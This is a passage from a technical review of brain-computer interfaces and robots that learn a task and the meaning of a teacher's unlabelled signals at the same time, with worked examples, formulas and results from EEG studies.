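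The learner may have accepted the wrong task, in which case the labels it copies are wrong for every move on which the accepted and intended targets disagree. This is a small share of the moves if the two targets are neighbouring squares, but it can be most of them if the targets are far apart.

### How the computation grows

The learner has to recompute all the scores after every signal, because each new signal changes the training data of nearly every decoder. With $T$ tasks and $M$ signals, one step takes $T \times M$ fits. On the grid, that is 2,500 fits after 100 moves and 12,500 after 500. The total number of fits in a session therefore grows with the square of its length. Each fit requires inverting a $d \times d$ matrix, which takes roughly $d^3$ operations. With 34 features, 25 tasks and 100 signals, a step takes about 100 million operations, which an ordinary computer can do well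 within the three seconds between moves. The Bhattacharyya coefficient needs only one fit per task at each step.

As Grizou points out, labelling the history once per task avoids a search over every combination of task and signal meaning. The learner considers at most 25 of the $10^{30}$ ways to label 100 signals. But the list of tasks can become very long when tasks have several parts. If the teacher wanted the cursor to visit two different squares in a particular order, there would be 600 tasks, and with three squares there would be 13,800. Each task would need its own labels and decoders at every step.

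## When can two tasks not be told apart, and what separates them?

In the corridor of seven squares, six hums were enough to rule out square 4 as the target. No number of hums would rule out square 1, because a target there reverses the label of every move. In this label swap, the low hums could mean "correct" with the target at the right end or "incorrect" with the target at the left end, and each new hum fits both equally well.

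Reversing the meanings of the signals is a problem only when a second task on the list fits the reversed meanings. Grizou suggests that visitors to the online vault enter 0000 while thinking of the central button as yellow and all the others as grey, and then enter it again with the colours reversed. The machine can find 0000 both times, because no other digit fits the reversed colours.

### The condition

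Call each combination of a state and an action a move, so that "right from square 3" is one move. Let $l_\xi(s,a)$ be the label that task $\xi$ gives to a move, and $\bar l_\xi(s,a)$ the other label. If the teacher gives the wrong label with probability $\alpha$, whichever label is right, then the probability of a signal is

$$p(e \mid s,a,\xi,\theta) = (1-\alpha)\,p(e \mid l_\xi(s,a),\theta) + \alpha\,p(e \mid \bar l_\xi(s,a),\theta)$$

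If another task $\xi'$ gives the same label as $\xi$ to every move the learner has made, the formula has the same value for both tasks with any decoder. The learner therefore cannot use the signals to tell the two tasks apart.

Now suppose $\xi'$ gives the opposite label to every move so far. Take any decoder $\theta$ and swap its two classes to get $\theta'$, so that "correct" in $\theta'$ looks like "incorrect" in $\theta$ and vice versa. The two reversals cancel, so $\xi'$ with $\theta'$ gives every signal the same probability as $\xi$ with $\theta$. If we know nothing about the decoder in advance, $\theta'$ is as plausible as $\theta$, and we again cannot tell the tasks apart.

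In both cases, the two tasks sort the moves into the same two groups and differ at most in which group counts as "correct". If the groups differ, the tasks can be told apart, because some pair of moves is in the same group under one task and in different groups under the other. If the true task separates the pair, the teacher's signals after the two moves will differ on average, which a task that groups them together cannot explain.

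So to tell two tasks apart, the learner needs at least one move that has the same label under both tasks and at least one that has opposite labels.

The exception is when every move so far has the same label under the true task, so the learner has heard only one kind of signal. Any task then fits the history if it is paired with a decoder in which "correct" and "incorrect" sound alike. The learner can exclude such decoders by assuming that the teacher's two signals differ, but it still has no example of the second signal.

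A wrong task can also give every move the same label. Two different sounds would then both mean "correct", much as one wrong digit in the PIN example made both buttons grey. Such a task scores worse when the signals are modelled with Gaussian classes, because a single class has to cover both sounds. Comparing the signals across moves also shows that the task is wrong, since if it were right, there would be no reason for one sound to follow steps to the right and the other to follow steps to the left.

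### The T-shaped world

Grizou and colleagues illustrate this with a T-shaped world of seven squares. The teacher wants the learner to reach the left end of the bar, G1. The learner has only two tasks on its list, reaching G1 and reaching the right end, G2. If the teacher hums low for "correct" and high for "incorrect", the moves and their labels are as follows.

| Move | Hum | Label if the target is G1 | Label if the target is G2 |
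|---|---|---|---|
| Left, along the bar | low | correct | incorrect |
| Right, along the bar | high | incorrect | correct |
| Up the trunk | low | correct | correct |
| Down the trunk | high | incorrect | incorrect |

A learner that moves only along the bar ends up with two opposite interpretations, both consistent. Either the target is G1 and low means "correct", or the target is G2 and low means "incorrect".

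A learner that moves only in the trunk learns what the hums mean, because a low hum means "correct" under either target, but it doesn't learn which target the teacher wants.

G2 fails when both kinds of move are considered together, because it requires a low hum to mean "incorrect" after a step left and "correct" after a step up.

Whether the learner can tell G1 from G2 depends on which moves it makes, not on their order. Suppose it has moved left once and down once. Under G1, the low hum means "correct" and the high hum means "incorrect". Under G2, both moves were wrong, so both hums mean "incorrect", as in a task that gives every move the same label. One step to the right rules out G2, because it produces another high hum, which would have to mean "correct" under G2 when the earlier one meant "incorrect".

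### Opposite corners

On the five-by-five grid, the cursor can make 80 different moves between neighbouring squares. If two targets are n steps apart, counting along rows and columns, 10n of these moves have opposite labels under the two targets.

| Two targets | Moves with opposite labels | Moves with the same label |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring squares | 10 | 70 |
| Two corners on the same side | 40 | 40 |
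| A corner and a neighbour of the opposite corner | 70 | 10 |
| Opposite corners | 80 | 0 |

With a calibrated decoder, distant targets are the easiest to separate, since nearly every signal counts against one of them. Without a calibrated decoder, a corner and a neighbour of the opposite corner are as hard to separate as two adjacent squares, because the wrong target mislabels only one move in eight once the signals' meanings are swapped. If the target is the top-right corner and its rival is the square next to the bottom-left corner along the bottom row, the only moves with the same label under both are those between the two leftmost columns, so the two targets cannot be told apart unless the cursor moves between those columns.

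Opposite corners have no such moves. In *Calibration-Free BCI Based Control*, Grizou and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot separate fully symmetric tasks, such as these or the two ends of the corridor. They suggest changing the list of tasks or adding an action that is valid only at the target.

The "target reached" action on the grid supplies the missing move, one that has the same label under both tasks. Announcing arrival in the middle of the grid is wrong whichever corner the teacher wants. If the teacher responds to it with the signal that has followed steps to the left, then steps to the left were wrong too. The action has the same label under both corners on 23 of the 25 squares.

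Announcing arrival does not help on the other two squares, which are the corners themselves. An announcement in the top-right corner is correct if that corner is the target and incorrect if the opposite one is, so it gets opposite labels under the two hypotheses, like every other move. The learner can tell the hypotheses apart by making an announcement that is wrong under both.

### Other ways to break a label swap

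A few signals with known meanings also separate every symmetric pair of tasks at once, because they show which group of signals means "correct". One known button is enough. EEG takes a few recordings, because any single one may be assigned to the wrong group. If the learner assigns each known recording to the right group 80% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, a majority of five recordings will be right about 94% of the time. Someone still has to collect those five recordings, which amounts to a very short calibration.

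The learner can also use general information about the signals. In EEG, the responses to errors have more power on average than the responses to correct moves. Iturrate and colleagues use this to adjust the score of each task. They measure a signal's power by squaring its 57 numbers and adding them up, which is $e_i^T e_i$ in matrix notation. The average power of class $k$ under task $\xi$ is

$$\bar p_k(\xi) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{M} p(l=k \mid e_i,\theta_k)\; e_i^T e_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{M} p(l=k \mid e_i,\theta_k)}$$

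Each signal counts in proportion to the probability that it belongs to the class. The corrected score is the pseudo-likelihood multiplied by the ratio of the two averages, with $w$ for "incorrect" and $c$ for "correct":

$$\bar P(D_M \mid \xi) = P(D_M \mid \xi)\,\frac{\bar p_w(\xi)}{\bar p_c(\xi)}$$

Suppose error responses have 20% more power. This multiplies the true task's score by 1.2. For the opposite corner, the classes are swapped, which divides its score by 1.2, so the true task leads by a factor of 1.44.

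The power ratio has only a weak effect because it enters the score once and does not build up as signals accumulate, whereas each additional announcement in the middle of the grid adds evidence. For two perfectly symmetric tasks, power alone could produce the ninefold lead the stopping rule requires only if error responses had more than three times the power of the others. Iturrate and colleagues rely on the "target reached" action to separate opposite corners and use the correction to make the method more robust.

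The correction also makes the method less general, because the learner starts with a rough idea of what "incorrect" looks like instead of treating the signals as arbitrary. If a person responded more strongly to correct moves than to incorrect ones, the correction would favour the wrong task. The correction also has no equivalent for a teacher who says "dog" and "cat", since neither word has to be louder than the other.

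### Why the obvious move can be useless

If the learner in the T-shaped world had a decoder, it should go straight to the bar, where one clear signal after a step to the left would show which end the teacher wants. Without a decoder, the same step reveals nothing by itself, and a learner that always looks for moves on which the two targets differ could stay on the bar forever. Grizou writes that finding the task and finding what the signals mean often require opposite actions.

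The learner could instead start with moves whose label is certain, like those in the trunk, and then look for the target, but most worlds have no such moves. On the grid, for example, every step between squares is right for some targets and wrong for others.

Grizou and colleagues resolve this by comparing the signals the learner should expect under each target, instead of the labels. After moves along the bar only, the learner expects a low hum for a step to the left under either target, although the hum's meaning would differ. A step down the trunk is "incorrect" under both targets, but the learner expects a high hum for "incorrect" if the target is G1 and a low hum if it is G2, so this step separates the targets. After moves in the trunk only, both targets give the same decoder, and a step to the left separates them because the learner expects a different hum under each.

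### Turning uncertainty into a plan

Comparing whole distributions of expected signals for every move and every pair of tasks takes too long for use between two moves of a cursor. In *Calibration-Free BCI Based Control*, Grizou and colleagues compare only the means of the distributions. If $S_{ij}(s,a)$ is the similarity of the signals expected under tasks $i$ and $j$, the uncertainty of a move is

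$$U(s,a) = -\sum_{i=1}^{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T} S_{ij}(s,a)\,p(\xi_i)\,p(\xi_j)$$

It is high when the likely tasks lead to dissimilar expectations.

Their next method, in *Interactive Learning from Unlabeled Instructions*, reuses the pseudo-likelihood. The learner cannot tell which signal will come next, so it draws 20 signals at random from the history and treats each as a possible response to the move. For each signal, it computes the factor that the signal would contribute to every task's score, then takes the variance of these factors across tasks. Each task is weighted by its current $W^{\xi}$, the confidence measure from the stopping rule, so tasks that the evidence has almost ruled out hardly count. The uncertainty of the move, $U(s,a)$, is the average of this variance over the 20 signals.

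The T-shaped world illustrates this measure. The example assumes that each hum has a probability of 0.8 in its own class and 0.2 in the other, and it ignores teacher errors and the confusion matrix. After moves along the bar only, a low hum following a step to the left would have a probability of 0.8 under both targets, so the variance is zero. A low hum following a step down would have a probability of 0.2 under G1 and 0.8 under G2, so the variance is 0.09. A high hum gives the same variances. After moves in the trunk only, the variance is 0.09 for the step to the left and zero for the step down. With a known decoder, the variances are the same as after moves in the trunk, because only the target is in doubt.

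The learner then treats $U(s,a)$ as a reward. Reinforcement learning commonly uses this kind of reward, called an exploration bonus, to send a machine where it can learn most. Value iteration, a standard way of solving a Markov decision process, finds the route that collects the most bonus over time, so the cursor can cross several uninformative squares to reach an informative one. Once a task passes the confidence threshold, the learner stops using the bonus and moves the cursor to the target.

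### Comparing strategies in simulation

In *Calibration-Free BCI Based Control*, Grizou and colleagues compared this joint planning with other ways of choosing moves. They used EEG recorded from ten people who had each judged a device's moves in two different problems. For each person and problem, they simulated 20 runs of up to 400 moves on the five-by-five grid. After each simulated move, the program drew a recording with the appropriate true label and passed it to the learner without that label.

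A greedy learner, which always follows the best route for the currently most probable target, identified no targets within 400 moves. A learner that considered only its uncertainty about the task also did poorly. Joint planning identified the first target fastest. The number of moves varied widely, mainly because some people's recordings were much easier to classify than others'.

Grizou and colleagues attribute the greedy learner's failure to a lack of exploration. The exception for histories with only one label suggests why this is so damaging. A greedy learner makes only moves that are correct under its own hypothesis. If that hypothesis is right, almost all the teacher's signals mean "correct", and the learner has hardly any examples of "incorrect" to confirm it with. Adding random moves helps, and Grizou reports good results for a policy that moved greedily half the time and randomly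 the other half.

The comparison in *Interactive Learning from Unlabeled Instructions* used artificial signals with 30 features, up to 500 moves and 100 simulations for each condition. Joint planning again needed the fewest moves, and the greedy learner rarely identified the target. Random moves worked fairly well, which Grizou and colleagues attribute to the open grid, where a random walk soon collects both kinds of information. They expect planning to matter more in a complex maze, but they did not test one. When the signals were so poor that even a decoder trained on true labels would have been right only 50 to 60% of the time, the learner did not reach the threshold within 500 moves, even with planning.

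These results measure how quickly each strategy identifies a target, not how well it steers the cursor, because all the strategies switched to the same greedy behaviour as soon as they passed the threshold.

### Planning with a model of the teacher

The bonus is a shortcut. A more complete treatment would use a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), an extension of the MDP in which the machine cannot see part of the state and keeps a probability distribution over it. The hidden part would contain both the task and the decoder, and the machine would choose moves by working out how the possible responses would change its beliefs about them.

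A learner that chooses its moves to identify the target would have to look more than one move ahead. At the start in the T-shaped world, any single signal leaves both targets equally likely, so no first move seems worth making. Looking two moves ahead shows that a step on the bar and a step in the trunk can together identify the target.

*Framing Human-Robot Task Communication as a POMDP* (Woodward and Wood, 2012) describes a system of this kind for a different ambiguity. A teacher wants a simulated robot to place one of three balls at one of four distances from another ball, which makes 24 possible tasks. The robot can light up balls, pick them up and slide them. The teacher's only signal is pressing the space bar to show approval. A press could refer to the choice of ball to move, the choice of the other ball or the distance, or it could be an accident. The hidden state contains both the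 task and the reason for each press.

Every half second, the robot considers the possible actions and responses over the next 2.5 seconds and chooses the action that should leave the least uncertainty about the task. Woodward and Wood measure uncertainty as entropy, $-\sum_x p(x)\log p(x)$, where $x$ runs over the possible tasks. Entropy is highest when all tasks are equally likely and zero when one is certain. The robot stops when one task has a probability above 98%.

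In a test with 22 teachers, the robot inferred the right task every time, in less than a minute. It could recover from mistakes. In one trial, the teacher accidentally pressed the space bar after three seconds, while the wrong ball was lit. The robot picked up that ball and tried it in various positions. As no further approval came, an accidental press became the more likely explanation, and after 36 seconds the robot put the ball down. Teaching took less time when a hidden person controlled the robot. Teachers rated that robot's intelligence at 9.3 out of 10 and the automatic one's at 8.3, but the difference was not statistically significant.

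Label swaps cannot arise in this system, because a deliberate press always means approval. Woodward and Wood also set the model of the teacher by hand. For instance, they assumed a 0.5% chance of an accidental press at each step and a chance of approval that rises for two seconds after the right ball lights up. The experiment is therefore evidence for planning under uncertainty about what a signal refers to, but it doesn't test learning an unknown decoder.

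A companion proposal, *Learning from Humans as an I-POMDP* (Woodward and Wood, 2012), would also model what the teacher believes about the robot. The robot could then notice that the teacher had misunderstood its question and correct the misunderstanding. But the computation grows exponentially with the number of layers of belief and the number of steps the robot looks ahead, and the proposal includes no experiment.

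### Learning to read teachers in advance

A machine can also learn how to interpret a teacher, and which questions to ask, by practising beforehand. Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2019), in *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*, trained two neural networks together on many small tasks. Only one network, the principal, receives the task, and it stands in for a human teacher of the other, the assistant. On a five-by-five grid with ten objects of two kinds, both gain a point when either collects an object of the right kind and lose a point when either collects one of the wrong kind. They can't send each other messages, so the assistant has to infer the right kind from how the principal moves. Over many practice tasks, the assistant learns a procedure for working out a new one, which is called meta-learning.

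The networks learned to seek information without an explicit bonus for doing so. When each could see only the adjacent squares, the assistant stayed with the principal until a move revealed which objects to collect, then went off on its own. In another version, the assistant received the answer in half of the tasks, so the principal could not tell whether it needed help. An assistant without the answer learned to ask by moving into the principal's view, and the principal answered by stepping towards the object only if it was worth collecting.

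Ten people later took the principal's place, each playing 20 games with a trained assistant and 20 alone. They averaged 4.2 points with the assistant and 3.8 without it. In 12% of the games with an assistant, it collected only the wrong kind of object. Excluding those games, the average was 4.7, about the same as for two networks trained together, so the remaining problem was inferring the task from a human's behaviour.

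Woodward and colleagues attribute these errors to conventions that the two networks developed together. In the experiment with restricted views, for example, a trained pair tended to make its first move in the same direction every time, but the direction differed between training runs. Practice thus gives the assistant strong expectations about what behaviour means. These expectations settle ambiguities quickly but mislead the assistant when a person follows another convention. The researchers suggest training each assistant with a population of partners so that it depends less on one partner's habits.

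## How well has the method worked with people?

Self-calibration has had live tests with people mainly on brain signals. The first version, for a robot taught by speech, ran mostly on recordings.

### The robot taught by voice

Grizou, Lopes and Oudeyer reported on their cube-arranging robot in *Robot Learning Simultaneously a Task and How to Interpret Human Instructions* (2013). The teacher's words could judge the robot's actions or give guidance such as "go left". A video shows Grizou teaching the robot by voice, but Grizou explains that the researchers used pre-recorded words and a software model of the robot's task for the measurements.

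In these simulations, the robot learned the task and the meanings of the words at the same time. It then learned a second task much faster because it could reuse the meanings it had already learned. Even a robot that already knew some words benefited from unknown ones. The speed of learning depended on which classifier the robot used and how it chose its actions.

Recorded words are real sounds that vary naturally, so this was a fair test of the algorithm. But a teacher's voice, unlike a recording, might change when the robot does something puzzling. The French abstract of *Learning from Unlabeled Interaction Frames*, which covers both lines of work, mentions real users only for the brain-signal experiments.

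### Replaying recorded brain signals

In *Interactive Learning from Unlabeled Instructions* (2014), Grizou and colleagues also used recordings, this time of error-related potentials. They compared self-calibration on the five-by-five grid with the standard procedure of training a decoder on 200, 300 or 400 labelled examples and then keeping it fixed. Each simulated session lasted 500 moves, including any calibration.

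A calibration of 400 moves left only 100 for reaching targets, so the cursor reached few. In one example, the self-calibrating learner identified its first target after 85 moves and its second after 134, using recordings that a trained decoder could classify with 80% accuracy. With the clearest recordings, it completed about 20 targets in a session. A calibration of 200 moves produced about as many correct targets as self-calibration, but also many wrong ones.

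With self-calibration, the first target was correct every time. With calibration, it was correct in only 23 to 57% of runs when the recordings allowed less than 90% accuracy, and in 73 to 76% when they allowed more. Grizou and colleagues attribute the difference to the fixed decoders, which could not improve during use. The decoders also had few errors to learn from, since only 40 of the 200 calibration examples (20%) were errors.

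The stopping rule may also have contributed. Two unmistakable signals are enough to give one target a ninefold lead over a rival, so a calibrated learner, which starts with a ready-made decoder, could commit to a target after a few moves. The self-calibrating learner did not start scoring targets until it had 44 signals. A calibrated learner with a stricter threshold might have made far fewer mistakes.

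The learner failed to reach the threshold with the poorest artificial signals, which suggests that some teachers might wait indefinitely. With somewhat better signals, the learner could also be wrong, though this happened only nine times in all the simulations.

The replay could not show how people respond to a cursor that is still learning. Grizou and colleagues point out that brain signals can change with the length of a session and how often the cursor makes mistakes, and people may change their behaviour if they think a robot has misunderstood them.

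### Four people control the cursor

The same group tested the method with four people aged 25 to 28 in *Calibration-Free BCI Based Control*, also from 2014. Each person completed five runs of 200 moves, with a new random target for each run. Grizou and colleagues report that the learner found the right target in all 20 runs.

Runs took 85 moves on average, or a little over four minutes, and ranged from 47 to 157 moves. The third and fourth participants each had at least one run more than twice as long as their shortest. The researchers compare this with the 300 to 600 examples that earlier studies used for calibration alone.

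This was good evidence that the method could work live, but 20 successes in 20 runs do not rule out a substantial error rate. If the runs were independent, a method that failed one time in eight would still succeed in all 20 about 7% of the time. The study also had no calibrated group for comparison.

The researchers also reused the recordings from their comparison of planning strategies to test a sudden change in the signals. After 400 moves, they switched to recordings from the same person during a different task. The learner recovered, and identified more than 20 targets in the next 400 moves, as long as a decoder trained on the old signals could still classify over 70% of the new ones correctly. For larger changes, the researchers suggest that starting again might be better.

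### Eight people and a longer session

Iturrate and colleagues ran the most informative study in 2015. Eight people, average age 28, each judged 500 moves on the grid, with a rest after every ten. Whenever the cursor reached a target, the experimenters set a new one, and everyone got the targets in the same order. A session took about 50 minutes. This was a harder test than the 2014 runs, because a wrong selection could put wrong labels into the data for later targets.

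For comparison, the researchers simulated standard calibration with the same people's recordings. They calibrated a decoder until its accuracy levelled off, then used it to control a simulated cursor for the rest of the 500 moves. They repeated this 100 times per person, which is why the table has fractions of targets. The number of moves to the first target includes those used for calibration.

| Participant | Self-calibration: moves to first target | Correct targets | Wrong targets | Simulated calibration: moves spent calibrating | Moves to first target | Correct targets | Wrong targets |
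|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | 16 | 2 | 213 | 240 | 10.33 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 131 | 9 | 1 | 246 | 287 | 5.50 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 265 | 3 | 1 | 190 | 324 | 1.78 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 232 | 2 | 2 | 101 | 337 | 0.59 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 132 | 5 | 3 | 234 | 318 | 2.60 | 0.02 |
| 6 | 142 | 10 | 0 | 300 | 340 | 4.62 | 0.09 |
| 7 | 79 | 4 | 3 | 82 | 310 | 0.48 | 0.36 |
| 8 | 240 | 6 | 0 | 252 | 290 | 5.91 | 0.05 |
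| **Mean** | **165** | **6.88** | **1.50** | **202** | **306** | **3.97** | **0.10** |

Every participant reached at least two correct targets without any calibration. The first target took 165 moves on average, or about nine minutes excluding rests, and later targets took about 60 moves. The cursor made fewer mistakes as it approached the first target, so the system was already learning before it had identified any target.

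Results varied widely between people, which the averages don't show. Participant 1 reached 16 correct targets, while participant 4 reached only two correct targets and two wrong ones. Participant 7 made the fastest first selection but got three of seven selections wrong, so a quick first selection is not a sign that the method is working well for someone.

The learner assigned the right label to more than 90% of each participant's signals, even for some people whose signals a trained decoder could classify with less than 60% accuracy. It could label most signals correctly even when it selected the wrong target, because nearby targets share most of their labels. For five participants, a decoder trained on the learner's labels was about as accurate as one trained on the true labels. For the other three, accuracy was about 8% lower.

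### Is the comparison with calibration fair?

Self-calibration reached significantly more correct targets and reached the first one sooner, but this advantage depends on counting calibration time. The calibrated cursor had about 298 moves left after calibration and reached one correct target for every 75 of them. Self-calibration reached one for every 73 moves of the whole session, so it was barely faster than the calibrated cursor was after calibration. Its lead of three targets is roughly what 202 extra moves would produce.

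The simulated baseline was also at a disadvantage because its decoder stayed fixed, although a calibrated system could relabel its past signals after each target, as the self-calibrating one did. In addition, its training data came from an exploring cursor whose error rate ranged from about 80% down to less than 10%. Iturrate and colleagues note that the two kinds of signal tend to be easier to tell apart when the error rate is steady, as it is in ordinary calibration.

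The rule for ending calibration may have been too lenient for some people, since accuracy only had to level off for five signals in a row. Participants 4 and 7 had the shortest calibrations and the worst results afterwards, with about half a correct target each. But their signals may have been so poor that more training would not have helped.

Three participants had also been through real calibration in an earlier study, which allows a small comparison. Their brain responses looked much the same in both studies, and their decoders were about equally accurate. Their calibration had taken 417 moves on average, and self-calibration reached about eight targets in that time. Iturrate and colleagues warn that three people are too few for a firm conclusion. These three also seem to have been easier cases than average, since the full group reached 6.88 correct targets in 500 moves.

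The main result in favour of calibration is its lower rate of wrong selections. Self-calibration selected 67 targets, of which 12 (18%) were wrong, while the simulated calibrated cursor was wrong about 2.5% of the time. In the 2014 replay, however, the calibrated learners made most of the mistakes, so the error rate of calibration evidently depends a great deal on how researchers set up the baseline.

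Iturrate and colleagues offer three explanations for the wrong selections. The decoder is unstable during the first targets. A system that selects more targets has more chances to be wrong. Participants may also have been confused when the cursor moved to gather information instead of heading for the target.

More chances to make mistakes cannot explain much, because at the calibrated cursor's error rate, 67 selections would have included fewer than two mistakes. The other two explanations are plausible but untested. The scoring rule could also have contributed, because the 2015 version left out the confusion matrix, the part that gives unreliable labels less weight. That might be why the cursor selected targets even for people with very unclear signals, and why some selections were wrong.

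Whether the faster start is worth the mistakes depends on how serious the mistakes are. On the study's averages, self-calibration does better if each wrong selection cancels out fewer than about two correct ones. If a wrong selection can be undone with one more selection, as with a mistyped letter, self-calibration leaves a net 5.4 correct selections and calibration leaves 3.9. If a mistake sends a wheelchair to the wrong room or makes a robot arm knock something over, calibration is probably the better choice.

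Calibration also becomes more attractive if someone will use the same decoder for months, because it then takes up only a small part of the total time. As a compromise, Iturrate and colleagues suggest starting with a few minutes of ordinary calibration and then continuing with self-calibration. They think this might have helped the three participants whose decoders performed worse because of wrong labels.

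### Borrowing a decoder from other people

The main alternative is to skip calibration for a new user by training a decoder on other people's calibration data. Because that data is already labeled with the signals' meanings, this generic decoder needs no list of possible tasks and cannot swap the labels. However, it requires different people's signals to look alike. This is a reasonable hope for error-related potentials, but the decoder would be useless for a teacher who has privately decided that "dog" means "correct".

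People's error-related potentials are only partly alike. Xavier Fidêncio, Klaes and Iossifidis (2022), in *Error-Related Potentials in Reinforcement Learning-Based Brain-Machine Interfaces*, found that studies reported different peaks at different times even for similar tasks. They could not identify a typical shape for each type of error.

Two years later they tried to build this variation into the training data. In *A generic error-related potential classifier based on simulated subjects*, Xavier Fidêncio, Klaes and Iossifidis (2024) generated brain signals for 15 simulated people, using software that models how activity inside the brain reaches the scalp. They varied the location, size and timing of the responses, produced 1,200 signals per person and trained a decoder on them.

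Researchers tested the method on people playing a snake game that sometimes turned the snake the wrong way. In one experiment, seven people played with the keyboard, wearing first dry electrodes, then wet ones. In another, 13 people played a version based on imagined movements. The table gives the balanced accuracy in per cent, which is the average of the accuracy on errors and the accuracy on correct events. Guessing would score 50.

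| Signals tested | Decoder trained on the same person | Trained on the other people in the experiment | Trained on simulated people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyboard game, dry electrodes | 78.8 | 71.2 | 62.7 |
| Keyboard game, wet electrodes | 82.3 | 72.6 | 71.0 |
| Imagined movements | not trained | 77.9 | 70.8 |

The simulated people were about as useful as real ones for teaching a decoder to recognise errors, but less useful for teaching it to recognise correct events. Xavier Fidêncio and colleagues suggest this is because few publications describe the brain's response to correct events in enough detail to simulate it. Both kinds of generic decoder were less accurate than a personal one.

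If a decoder's mistakes are random, a signal read with 73% accuracy carries a little under half as much information as one read with 82% accuracy, so a learner would need about twice as many moves to find a target. On the grid, that could still be quicker than calibrating for 200 moves first.

Earlier studies, which Xavier Fidêncio and colleagues summarise, mostly found a similar loss of accuracy. In 2011, Iturrate and colleagues trained a decoder on three people and tested it on a fourth. Its accuracy averaged 70%, compared with 76% for personal decoders. Schönleitner and colleagues found a bigger difference among 12 people, with 72.7% for decoders trained on other people and 88.3% for personal ones.

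But Lopes-Dias and colleagues found no significant difference between generic and personal decoders in a study of 15 people. The generic decoder recognised 72.6% of errors and the personal ones 70.0%, with similar results for correct events. People whose personal decoders were worse than average often did better with the generic one, while some of those with good personal decoders did worse. So the advantage of a personal decoder seems to depend on how clear the person's own training data are.

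No study in this group compares a generic decoder with self-calibration on the same people and the same task. Accuracy figures from different experiments cannot show which is better, especially because self-calibration can identify a target even when its decoder is not very accurate.

### What researchers have done since

In January 2019, Grizou was still looking for a real-world application of self-calibration that would be useful to many people. The vault puzzle and the PIN pads came later, and research on brain-controlled spellers without labelled data continued.

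Recent work on teaching robots with error-related potentials has instead trained the decoder first. Kim, Shin and Lee (2025), in *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, used labelled recordings from 12 people, leaving out the person whose signals each decoder would interpret. The decoder's estimate of whether the person had seen an error became part of the reward for a simulated robot arm, which had to pick up a can and move it past four obstacles.

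Late in training, the arm succeeded in 39% of attempts with brain feedback. It succeeded in 54% of attempts with a detailed reward that the researchers designed by hand. It never succeeded when it was rewarded only for finishing the task and avoiding collisions. The results varied widely between runs. Most decoders were 70 to 90% accurate, but some less accurate ones also helped.

A follow-up, *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (Kim, Shin and Jang, 2025), varied the weight given to the brain feedback. The success rate rose from 22% without feedback to 37% at a weight of 0.3, then fell to 14% at 0.5. A robot that relies too heavily on a noisy decoder can therefore do worse than one that ignores it. The paper gives conflicting accounts of whether each decoder was trained on other people's data or on the participant's own, so it is weak evidence that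 a decoder trained on some people works for others.

Both studies replayed recordings of people who had watched a different robot, so no one watched the arm itself. The follow-up describes feeding these recordings to the decoder in sequence, but doesn't explain how the recordings matched the arm's movements. The results show what a robot might do with such feedback, but don't yet show that a person could teach it this way.

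Other recent studies also start with labelled data. Yasuhara and Nambu trained a decoder on data from people doing one task, then tested it offline on data recorded while they did several at once. *Transfer learning for EEG-based BCIs* compares methods for transferring decoders between people, many of which still use some task data from the new user. *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (December 2025) still described calibrating for each user, or adapting the decoder during use, as an obstacle for many systems. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) said the same of EEG interfaces in general in *Render EEG-Based Brain–Computer Interfaces Calibration-Free*.

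Transfer now appears to be the more common approach to error-related potentials, though this is based on only a handful of papers, and others may use joint inference. One likely reason is that a robot arm moving freely among obstacles has no short list of possible tasks for joint inference to test.

The two approaches could also work together. When Schönleitner and colleagues updated their generic decoder with labelled signals from the new user, its accuracy rose from 72.7% to 84.3%. When they used its own guesses as labels instead, accuracy fell to 68.5%. The generic decoder lacked a source of reliable labels, and self-calibration could be one, since on the grid it got more than 90% of labels right without asking the user for any.

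## What can replace labelled examples besides a list of possible tasks?

A list of possible tasks is useful because each task implies a label for every signal. Other knowledge about an interaction can also narrow down the labels. In a brain-controlled speller, for example, the designers choose what flashes on the screen, so they know how often the letter the user wants will flash without knowing which letter it is.

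### One flash in six

The classic speller shows a six-by-six grid of characters and flashes the rows and columns in random order while the person attends to one character. When the row or column containing that character flashes, the EEG contains a P300, a positive voltage about 300 milliseconds after a rare event that matters to the person. The character is in one of the six rows and one of the six columns, so one flash in six evokes the response.

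*A Bayesian Model for Exploiting Application Constraints to Enable Unsupervised Training* (Kindermans, Verstraeten and Schrauwen, 2012) builds this pattern into a decoder that needs no labelled data. The speller repeats its flashes up to 15 times per character, and the row containing the wanted character is the same each time. The paper compares this to a multiple-choice exam in which the same option is correct for every question.

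Their decoder is a set of weights that turns each EEG response into a single number, high for wanted flashes and low for the rest. It learns by expectation-maximisation (EM), a standard procedure for fitting a model when some of the data are hidden. The computer

1. starts with random weights;
2. uses them to estimate, for each character spelled so far, how probable it is that each row and each column was the wanted one;
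3. retrains the weights on all the responses, with each possible labelling counting in proportion to its probability;
4. repeats the second and third steps.

If the random weights are slightly better than chance, the right rows get slightly more probability, so the next decoder trains on slightly better labels.

If the random weights are slightly worse than chance, the same process can lead to a decoder with the labels swapped. But a swapped decoder fits the data badly, because it makes five of the six rows look wanted, while the model allows only one. EM improves a decoder in small steps and may get stuck at a poor solution, so the researchers start with ten pairs of decoders. The two in each pair have opposite weights, so if one starts below chance, the other starts above it. The computer then uses the decoder that makes the recorded data most probable.

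This method still relies on a list of possible tasks, since the computer has to consider each row and column. Because only one in six flashes is wanted, swapping the two labels leaves a visible misfit. If half of the flashes were wanted, a swap would be much harder to notice.

The method depends on repetition as well as on the proportion. Kindermans and colleagues replayed recordings from 22 people, starting each time with an untrained decoder and adding one character at a time. The decoder got 93.1% of characters right with 15 repetitions per character, 85.6% with ten, and 61.2% with five. In a harder set of recordings, one person's accuracy with five repetitions was 9%, compared with about 3% for guessing.

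It also avoids labelling errors made during calibration. A paralysed person who attends to the wrong letter may have no way to tell anyone, and the decoder then trains on wrong labels.

### A test with six tones

In *True Zero-Training Brain-Computer Interfacing*, Kindermans, Schreuder and colleagues (2014) tried the method live with ten people, using sounds instead of flashes. Six loudspeakers around the listener each played a different tone, and the listener silently counted how often one of them played. The computer made a selection after 90 tones, 15 from each speaker. There are roughly $10^{27}$ ways to label the 90 responses as counted or not counted, but only six are consistent with the listener counting a single tone. Even when the computer picks the wrong tone, it mislabels only that tone and the counted one, and labels the other four correctly.

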